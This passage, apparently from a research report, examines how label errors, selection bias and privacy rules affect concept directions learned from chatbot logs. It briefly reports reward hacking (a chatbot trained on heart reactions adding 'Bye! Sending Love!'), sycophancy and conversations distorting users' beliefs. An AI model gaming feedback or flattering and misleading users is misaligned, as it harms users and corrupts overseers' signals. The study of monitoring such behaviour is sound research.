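Format can mislead in a similar way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and did not generalise to free-form prompts of any style. Format may be just as closely tied to the concept being studied in conversation logs if, for example, refusals are plain paragraphs and full answers contain headings and lists.

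Relying on wording matters least for refusal, which is usually recognisable from the text, and most for deception, because a deliberate falsehood and an honest mistake can have exactly the same wording.

Anthropic's filtering experiment suggests that activations can reveal more than a judge notices in the text, since the ranking still worked after the judge removed the explicit cases. But subtle textual cues could have survived the filter. A researcher who learned a direction from natural pairs could check for this by training a classifier on the text alone and comparing it with the direction on new conversations. If the text classifier did equally well, monitoring with activations might still take less compute, but the direction's accuracy would not be evidence that it captures anything beyond the wording.

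## Selection bias: which interactions leave feedback behind

Users rate, flag or correct only some of the answers they read, and those answers may differ from the rest. This selection bias can give a researcher the wrong direction even with a large log, the right model and a reliable way to tell refusals from full answers. It is more harmful than random labelling mistakes, which mostly make the direction less precise, because it can change what the direction represents.

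### Random errors shorten a direction

Suppose a researcher sorts answers into refusals and full answers, then subtracts the second group's average activation from the first's. Let μ₁ be the true average for refusals and μ₀ the true average for full answers. Let a be the share of the "refusal" group that are really full answers, and b the share of the "full answer" group that are really refusals. If the misplaced answers are typical of their true kind, the two groups have the averages

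(1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀ and bμ₁ + (1 − b)μ₀,

and the difference between them is

(1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀).

When a + b is below 1, the errors shrink the difference but don't change its direction. The difference is zero when a + b equals 1 and reverses when a + b is greater than 1. The earlier figures for tagging errors in clinicians' additions follow from this formula.

The shares a and b differ from the error rates people usually quote for a classifier. Suppose 1% of 100,000 answers are refusals, and a classifier misses 10% of the refusals and mistakes 2% of the full answers for refusals. Its "refusal" group then contains 900 refusals and 1,980 full answers, so a is 69%, while b is only about 0.1%. The difference shrinks to 31% of its true length. Rescaling it is easy, but matching the precision of perfect labels would take roughly ten times as many examples. Random errors therefore greatly increase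 the number of examples needed for rare behaviours, but the direction is still right on average.

### Selection can turn it

Suppose that every label is correct, but the researcher uses only the refusals that users flagged. In a new toy model, refusing moves the activation by (1, 0), and writing a long response instead of a short one moves it by (0, 1). Half of the refusals are short, and so are half of the full answers, so refusal and length are independent. Users flag a short refusal with probability 0.4, perhaps because it seems curt, and a long one with probability 0.1.

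Out of 1,000 refusals, users flag 200 short ones and 50 long ones, so 80% of the flagged refusals are short. The average activation is (1, 0.2) for the flagged refusals and (0, 0.5) for all full answers. The difference is (1, −0.3), which is about 17° from the true refusal direction (a cosine of about 0.96). Adding enough of this vector to turn a full answer into a refusal would also move the activation 30% of the way from long to short.

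The angle depends on how strongly the activations represent length. If the step from short to long is (0, 2), twice as large as the step from compliance to refusal, the same flags give (1, −0.6). The cosine falls to 0.86 and the angle grows to 31°. As with unbalanced contrast pairs, more data would not help. Checking the labels would not reveal the problem either, because every flagged refusal really is a refusal.

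Selection is harmless here if it works the same way in both groups. If the full answers were also 80% short, answer length would cancel out of the difference. Selection is also fairly harmless if it depends only on the strength of the concept. If users flag only the strongest refusals, the difference grows but keeps its direction, provided strong refusals don't differ from weak ones in other ways.

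A sparse shift autoencoder should be less sensitive to selection than an average, but it also fails if selection removes nearly all the pairs that separate two concepts.

### Who gives feedback

Music ratings give unusually direct evidence that people's opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed users of Yahoo's LaunchCast radio service in 2006. Among 5,400 users with enough earlier ratings, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, 78% said so of songs they hated, and 37% of songs they felt neutral about. The users then rated ten songs chosen at random, and gave them four or five stars far less often than songs they had chosen to rate.

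About 1,700 ratings were for songs the same user had already rated, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so people had not become harsher in the survey. Part of the gap came from listeners influencing which songs the service played, which meant they heard more music they liked. Chatbot users similarly influence what they see through their requests.

Feedback on chatbots can be much sparser. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's AI chatbot gave a heart, called a Love reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered on messages involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting every message without one as a negative example. The model sometimes penalised justified refusals,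 and filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly.

Training a chat model too hard on this reward made it start adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had apparently learned when people leave hearts as well as what they like. A direction built from messages with and without hearts would probably also encode farewells for the same reason.

The people who give feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among over 500,000 rated interactions, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the model, its users or their decisions to leave a rating. For example, as models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other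 kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback.

In 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025, they found no case in which a user visibly adopted a distorted value judgement, but the rated data contained enough such cases to calculate an approval rate. This is what one would expect if people rate unusual conversations more often, though the difference in dates may explain some of it.

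### Weighting by inverse propensity

The propensity of an interaction is the probability that it leaves feedback. If the propensities are known, a researcher can undo the selection by giving each flagged interaction a weight of one divided by its propensity. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this idea to recommender systems, which learn from ratings that users choose to give. In the worked example, the weights restore the original balance of short and long refusals:

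| Refusals | In the log | Chance of a flag | Flagged | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 2.5 | 500 |
| Long | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 500 |

The weighted average activation of the flagged refusals is (1, 0.5), and subtracting the average for full answers gives (1, 0), the true direction.

The general argument is short. To estimate the average activation of N refusals, calculate

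(1/N) Σ aᵢ/pᵢ

over the flagged ones, where aᵢ is the activation of refusal i and pᵢ is its propensity. Refusal i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and contributes aᵢ/pᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is aᵢ. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) gives the same proof for errors in predicted ratings. The argument requires every propensity to be above zero, because no weight can recover a kind of refusal that nobody flags.

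Small propensities cause problems even when they are above zero. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) warns that a few large weights can dominate the estimate. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 250 flagged refusals in the example are equivalent to about 160 equally weighted ones. If users flagged long refusals with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, only five long refusals would be flagged, each with a weight of 100, and the effective size of the whole flagged sample would fall to about 20.

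The greater difficulty is that the true propensities are often impossible to know, as *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out. An approximate value still helps. If the researcher believed that users flag short refusals with probability 0.3 instead of 0.4, the length component would be −0.07 and the angle about 4°, down from 17°. But the researcher can make this correction only if they know that length affects flagging.

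### When silence is not disapproval

Many signals are one-sided. People may copy an answer they like, but someone who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, a method for such signals. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have liked it but not been inclined to act, disliked it but been willing to copy a better one, or disliked it and been unwilling to copy any answer.

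Two small networks, built on a frozen language model, estimate the probability p that the user likes an answer and the probability t that the user is inclined to act. If the user stays silent, the probability that they liked the answer anyway is

p(1 − t)/(1 − pt).

Suppose p is 0.6. Silence lowers the probability only to 0.57 if users rarely copy this kind of answer (t = 0.1), but to 0.13 if t is 0.9. Training alternates between calculating these probabilities and using them as labels to update both networks.

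Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of rated answers, hiding most of the ratings to simulate users who leave no feedback. The table shows how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained (R²).

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
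| Best other method tested | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

This version of weighting helps little on its own because it still treats silence as dislike. A chat model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 0.926 for safety on adversarial requests, compared with 0.838 when the reward model treated silence as dislike.

These results are good evidence that the method can handle missing feedback, but not that it corrects selection bias. In the simulation, every liked answer in a data set had the same chance of receiving feedback, whatever its topic or length, and disliked answers never received any. The simulation therefore did not include patterns such as users flagging short refusals more often than long ones.

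The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased also assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct, which the data can't ensure. Users copy an answer with probability pt, so an answer that 80% like and 10% would act on is copied as often as one that 10% like and 80% would act on. The training objective stays the same if the two networks swap roles. Wang and colleagues also assume that, for a given answer, a user's inclination to act doesn't depend on whether they like it. The Yahoo survey suggests this would be false for music ratings.

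### Recovering average quality from thumbs ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, study thumbs ratings, where both approval and disapproval leave a trace but dissatisfied users respond more often. Let q be the share of answers that are good, and let r₊ and r₋ be the probabilities that satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Then

share of answers with a thumbs-up = q·r₊,
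share of answers with a thumbs-down = (1 − q)·r₋.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates give two equations, but there are three unknowns: the share of answers that are good, the response rate for good answers, and the response rate for bad ones. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, half of the answers could be good, with response rates of 10% for good answers and 20% for bad ones, or 80% could be good, with rates of 6.25% and 50%.

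Morandi and Viswanathan resolve this with assumptions about how users respond. Their hierarchical Bayesian model sorts conversations into topics and estimates all three unknowns for each topic, pulling the estimates for topics with little feedback towards the overall pattern. Its priors are that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Its prior on quality is weak.

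The researchers took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10 (62.5% of them). They excluded about half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic. They then simulated feedback, varying how much more often dissatisfied users could respond. The table gives the error in estimated quality, in percentage points.

| Highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates | Raw ratings | Weighting by each topic's response rate | Hierarchical model |
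|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The hierarchical model's estimates are within about 4 to 13 points of the true quality, a large improvement over the raw ratings when the bias is strong. When dissatisfied users respond no more often than satisfied ones, the model does worse than the raw ratings because it corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. At a ratio of 10, its 95% intervals contained the true quality in all 50 repeated simulations, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

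The starting beliefs also suited the simulation, because they assumed a 7% response rate for satisfied users, the midpoint of the simulated range of 2% to 12% across topics. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend resetting these beliefs using each service's own thumbs counts, which would be essential for a signal as rare as Meta's hearts.

### From quality to a direction

Both methods estimate how good answers are. To correct a concept direction, a researcher would have to replace "the user liked it" with the concept, such as refusal, estimate how the chance of feedback depends jointly on the concept and every feature that might mix with it, and then weight the activations by the inverse of that chance. The topic model lets response rates vary with topic and satisfaction but not with length, so it would not correct the 17° error. ImplicitRM's networks take the whole answer as input and could in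 principle pick up the effect of length, but nobody appears to have tested either method on concept directions.

Refusal has a simpler solution, because the owner of the full log can use a classifier to find the refusals that nobody flagged. A researcher can then average over all the refusals and ignore the flags. Counting the flagged share of short and long refusals would also give the propensities directly, but the average doesn't require them.

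Weighting to correct for selection bias is most necessary, and hardest, when feedback is the only sign that the behaviour occurred, for example when a user reports that some advice turned out to be false. Nobody knows how many similar answers went unreported, so we cannot estimate the propensity by counting.

### What a deployer can randomise or match

A deployer has options that an outside researcher lacks, because it controls which answers users see and whom it asks for feedback.

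Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of Meta's chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Random assignment makes the groups of users alike on average, so that version caused the increase. The experiment doesn't show which change in the version was responsible. The most visible one was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, but other features may have changed too.

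A deployer could randomly show either a short or a long version of the same refusal. This would break any link between length and the kind of request, but not the link between length and flagging. In the worked example, refusal and length were already independent, and selecting answers by flag still rotated the direction. The deployer would therefore have to analyse every assigned answer, flagged or not. Deployers also should not assign some behaviours at random, such as deceiving users about medical advice.

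Asking for feedback on randomly chosen answers reduces selection bias in the flags. If everyone replied, every answer would have the same propensity and no weighting would be needed. But some people won't reply. Suppose 60% of users reply when asked about a short refusal and 40% when asked about a long one. The sample would be 60% short, and the angle would fall from 17° to about 6°. The deployer knows whom it asked, so it can measure the difference in reply rates and weight for it. It can't correct this way when people don't reply for reasons the log doesn't record, such as their mood. Even the Yahoo study had this limit, because its participants had chosen to click on a link.

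Matching requires no new data. If each flagged refusal is compared with a full answer of the same length, both groups are 80% short and the difference is (1, 0), without any estimate of the propensities. But if users also flag refusals that sound condescending, and nobody has measured condescension, then condescension stays in the direction. The matched refusals are also mostly short, so if the model represents short and long refusals differently, the direction will describe the short ones better.

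### Behaviour that users never meet or never notice

None of these remedies can recover a behaviour that doesn't occur in the log. For example, if nobody on a service makes the requests that would lead a model to sabotage its work, the log contains no cases of sabotage to reweight or match, and researchers would still need generated prompts to study it.

Behaviour that users don't notice is harder to deal with, because it is logged but the feedback on it is misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they showed signs of adopting false beliefs with Claude's help. They gave below-average ratings when they had visibly acted against their own values or judgement, probably because many of them expressed regret. Asking for feedback at random would reach more of the people with false beliefs, but many would say the conversation went well. GPT-4o's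 users likewise seemed to approve of its flattery, and some chatbot users praise answers to harmful requests.

Asking users again weeks later might catch some regrets. Otherwise, the label has to come from a source other than the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, a language model judged 1.5 million conversations sampled at random from ordinary traffic. It found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of them, or about 1,100 conversations. That could be enough to find a direction if researchers generated a more honest answer to pair with each one.

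More than 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, and an earlier screening step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Random errors would only shorten the direction. But if the judge catches emphatic flattery and mostly misses the subtle kind, the direction will be skewed towards emphasis, just as the flagged refusals were skewed towards brevity.

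## Privacy limits on using conversations and activations

A developer can use a language model to label conversations that users never rated, but only if it has permission to run the model on them. The developer's agreements with users and data-protection law determine what it may do with its logs. These rules also determine which conversations stay in the logs, so they affect the accuracy of a concept direction estimated from them.

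### What developers let themselves do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train on consumers' conversations unless a privacy setting prevents it. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 4 June 2026, lists model training and research among its purposes. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains how users can opt out. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated on 27 March 2026 with further answers dated 5 May, links training to a setting called Keep Activity.

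Anthropic changed its approach in 2025. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, it had trained on consumer chats only if users turned a setting on, and now does so unless they turn it off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. The retention periods below for Anthropic come from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

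| Consumer accounts | OpenAI (June–August 2026) | Google Gemini (March–May 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Unless the user opts out | While Keep Activity is on | While the model-improvement setting is on |
| If an opted-out user sends feedback | May train on the whole conversation | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | May use what the user reported |
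| How long chats last | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | 18 months by default | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days |
| What can last longer | De-identified chats from users who allowed training | Chats read by human reviewers, up to 3 years | De-identified training data and feedback, up to 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years |

The exceptions for feedback matter most here because they cover many of the conversations that would supply natural pairs. Anthropic also makes an exception for flagged conversations. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes an undated clause that lets Anthropic use flagged conversations to "advance AI safety research" even if the user has opted out. ConductAtlas describes similar exceptions in its summary of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Google's settings do not stop it from turning chats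 into anonymised data to improve its services.

Google's human reviewers also create pairs by suggesting better responses to some of the chats they read. These pairs have the same authorship problem as edits, since the model wrote only one of the two texts.

Business customers have stronger protection. OpenAI does not train on their data by default, and Anthropic's 2025 change did not apply to them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2026, the company normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for safety work, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic was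 dropping this requirement for businesses, many of which had found the models hard to use with sensitive data. Anthropic's new system will store monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls.

Many tasks in which a model works for days inside a company's systems are therefore off limits unless the customer agrees. Deception or sabotage could do more damage in those tasks than in a casual chat, so consumer logs may leave out some of the most important cases.

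These policies list purposes but don't specify research techniques. Recording activations on users' chats to study sycophancy plausibly counts as research or as improving the model, but that is an inference from broad wording.

### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Consent is one basis, but OpenAI and Google mostly rely on another, legitimate interests, when they use chats for training and research. A company using this basis must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that people's rights do not outweigh it. Users can object to their data being used this way. Data about health, religion and sexual orientation has extra protection, and people discuss all three with chatbots.

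The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify developing an AI model, depending on the case. It also said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. A steering vector learned from users' chats would presumably raise the same question of anonymity.

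The rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package with an article that would allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests. As late as 15 April 2026, a draft from the member states rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position they later agreed on, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a version of it.

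Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI*, published on 23 October 2026, that companies could simply assume that their interest in AI overrides users' rights, and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties. Others describe a smaller change. Il Sole 24 Ore describes legitimate interests as a basis that authorities already accept for AI, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* says the Council's additions clarify the lawful ground and the need for safeguards. When White wrote on 22 October, the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations on a final text could start.

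For activations, the definition of personal data may matter more. The Commission wanted to narrow it, so that data would not necessarily count as personal for an organisation that could not identify the person. The Council kept the existing definition. A working paper from the Council of the EU proposes to write more of the current test into the regulation, including whether anyone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Under that test, activations with no name attached can still be personal data if someone could turn them back into text.

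### Analysing conversations without reading them

Developers already study conversations in ways that keep staff from reading them. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as its language and a short summary of the topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
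2. Clio computes an embedding of each summary and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A language model gives each cluster a title and description, again without private details. Clio drops clusters that come from too few users, and a further automated check looks for private information that got through.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse from broad themes to narrow ones.

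Clio recovered the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy when tested on artificial conversations with known topics. It protects privacy with several imperfect filters and offers no mathematical guarantee. Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, produces similar summaries with such a guarantee, called differential privacy.

Neither kind of output can replace natural pairs. An activation depends on every token before it, and a summary such as "user asks for feedback on a business plan" keeps almost none of them. Running a summary through the model would show how it represents a description of flattery, not its state while flattering someone. Clustering also loses the link between a first answer and its replacement, and the minimum cluster size excludes rare behaviour.

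Clio could still help developers choose pairs. For instance, it might show that users often regenerate answers about copyright. A developer could then run the original pairs through the model in the same protected system, subtract the activations, and export only the average difference. No published version of Clio appears to do this.

Companies are also building automated analysis for customers whose data they cannot keep. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and shows OpenAI's staff only the category and severity of an alert. The same arrangement could in principle return an average activation difference, but customers would have to agree to this new use of their data.

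### Does storing activations protect users?

Research on reconstructing text from activations suggests that deleting the text and keeping only the activations does little to protect users.

Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that short texts can be recovered from their embeddings. Their method generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the target embedding, and uses a trained model to correct the candidate. After repeated corrections, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

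A language model's activations can reveal even more. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou and colleagues proved that when a standard transformer is trained from random weights, different prompts produce different final-token activations, except in cases that have probability zero. They also made billions of comparisons in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

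Their reconstruction method, SipIt, needs the model's weights and one layer's activation at every token. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries possible tokens until one reproduces it. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position. Because SipIt searches for one token at a time instead of whole sentences, the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. It recovered the tested prompts exactly.

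Storing only the final token's activation would make recovering the text much harder. The proof implies that only one text fits, but finding it could require searching an enormous number of combinations. Anyone with the model can still easily check a guess by running the suspected message through it and seeing whether the activation matches.

Differences between activations are safer to store than the activations themselves, but they can expose private information in the same way. In the first toy model, if a developer stores only the difference (2, 0) between an apologetic refusal and the apologetic answer that replaced it, someone who knows that answer can compute its activation, (1, 2), and add the difference to get the refusal's activation, (3, 2). Similarly, when a user edits a model's draft, someone who has the draft and the stored difference could recover the activation of the user's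 private version.

Raw activations therefore need roughly the same protection as the conversations they came from. OpenAI takes a similar approach to key and value tensors, which a model computes from its activations and reuses to avoid repeating computation. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI encrypts these tensors when it caches them on its own machines and keeps them for no more than 24 hours.

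### A private average direction

A concept direction averaged over thousands of users reveals much less about each of them. Differential privacy makes this precise by limiting how much any one user can affect the result. A procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one user's data. With ε = 0.9 and δ = 0.000001, replacing one user's data can make a result at most about 2.5 times as likely, plus one in a million.

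Suppose each of n users contributes one activation difference with 4,096 coordinates. The developer rescales the differences by a fixed factor and shortens any that are still longer than 1. It then averages them and adds random noise. Replacing one user can move the average by at most 2/n, because the largest possible change is from a vector of length 1 to its opposite. The standard formula gives the noise in each coordinate a bell curve with standard deviation

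σ = (2/n) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε ≈ 11.8/n.

The whole noise vector is √4096 = 64 times as long as that, or about 754/n. If the true average has length 0.2, the cosine between the noisy average and the true one is about

0.2 / √(0.2² + (754/n)²).

| Users | Length of the noise | Cosine with the true average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 7,000 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 0.94 |

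These figures leave out ordinary sampling error, which is much smaller. If every difference has length 1, the sampling error has a length of about 0.04 with 500 users and 0.01 with 10,000.

Directions for common concepts can therefore remain usable under this protection, but those for rare concepts may not. In the earlier estimate, a million conversations yielded about 7,000 correction pairs for the amount of detail, 470 for refusal and 20 for deception. If each pair came from a different user, the direction for detail would be fairly accurate, the one for refusal would be mostly noise, and the one for deception would be no better than a random direction.

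Adding noise for privacy means the developer needs far more data, even for common concepts. About 220 pairs like these would give a cosine of 0.95 without noise, but the developer needs about 11,500 users to reach the same cosine with it. However, the noise shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so a service with ten times as many conversations could reach 4,700 users for refusal and a cosine of about 0.78.

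A developer could also reduce the number of dimensions. If it used public pairs to choose 64 dimensions that contain the true direction, the noise would be an eighth as long, and 500 users would give a cosine of about 0.73 instead of 0.13. Any part of the direction outside those dimensions would be lost.

Shortening the vectors can also bias the average. If refusals of long requests produce the longest differences, the length limit reduces their weight. The privacy guarantee also weakens each time the developer publishes another result from the same users. By the simplest bound, publishing ten directions at ε = 0.9 each could bring the total ε to 9. Training a sparse shift autoencoder would probably require more data than computing an average, because training uses the pairs many times and the developer would have to add noise at each step.

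The noise also protects only what the developer publishes. Its systems still process the original conversations, so the developer needs a legal basis for that.

### Whose conversations remain

Asking for consent changes who is in the data. In 2009, Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their medical records. About two thirds agreed. They differed from the patients who did not, but not in a consistent way, so no general rule could have corrected for the difference. Chatbot users who opt out may also differ from those who don't in ways that are hard to correct for.

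The feedback exceptions also distort the data, because they let the developer use opted-out users' conversations only when those users left feedback. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 40% of them with users who have opted out, and users leave feedback on 1% of conversations in both groups. The developer may use all 600,000 conversations from users who allow training, including 6,000 with feedback, but only the 4,000 with feedback from users who opted out. Opted-out users then account for 40% of the usable conversations with feedback and none of those without it.

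If opted-out users discuss more sensitive subjects, a direction computed by comparing the two groups would partly represent sensitivity. Weighting for uneven feedback cannot correct this bias, because these users' other conversations have no chance of entering the data. The developer could exclude opted-out users from both groups, which would also respect their choice more fully, but the direction would then be based only on people who allow training.

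People who allow training may still keep particular conversations out of it by using temporary or incognito chats, which all three companies offer and do not train on. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its October 2026 guidance, and Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours. Users might well choose this mode for questions about their health or relationships, where sycophancy could do the most harm.

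Deletion has a similar effect. When users delete their chats, Anthropic normally removes them within 30 days but may keep flagged ones for two years. Refusals are probably common among flagged chats, so old logs could contain many refusals but few ordinary answers from the same period. Comparing those refusals with recent answers would make it hard to separate refusal from differences between earlier and current models.

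De-identification changes the text. If a tool replaces a name with a placeholder in both members of a pair, most of the effect should cancel, but if a user's edit adds a name, only the edited version has the placeholder, and its effect is included in the difference in activations. Computing the activations before de-identification avoids this problem, but the stored vectors then contain the private details. Even de-identified text may have to stay private, as the clinicians' real edits did.

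Removing names and addresses still leaves in much private information. In *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 study of WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that people revealed sexual preferences and drug use, which tools that look for personal identifiers do not catch. A stricter filter would remove more of these conversations, but also more of the personal advice that a study of sycophancy needs.

### What outside researchers can do

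Outside researchers can start with WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the LMArena comparisons. If they use the logged requests to sample new answers from an open model, they can publish the resulting directions without publishing anyone's messages. Researchers still have a duty to protect the people in these logs even though the logs are public, and European law still applies to those who process them in the EU.

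How users consented also varies between collections. A researcher who wants to study sensitive subjects has a stronger case for using WildChat, whose users knew they were sharing their logs in exchange for access, than ShareChat, whose users may have made a link public only to show a friend one answer.

Volunteers could donate real pairs of original and regenerated answers, which the public logs lack. OpenAI lets users export their ChatGPT history, and European law gives people a right to move their data elsewhere. The export file has stored each conversation as a tree, with a regenerated answer as a branch beside the original. Volunteers could remove any conversations they want to keep private before donating the rest. They would not be typical users, however, and researchers would still lack the weights of the model that wrote the answers.

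Outsiders need the developer's help to study activations from a closed model. They could write the code that selects pairs and computes the average, test it on an open model and a public log, and ask the developer to run it internally. The developer would return only the number of pairs, the noisy average and the results of agreed tests. The developer would also have to run the steering tests, because outsiders can't use the direction to steer a model they can't access.
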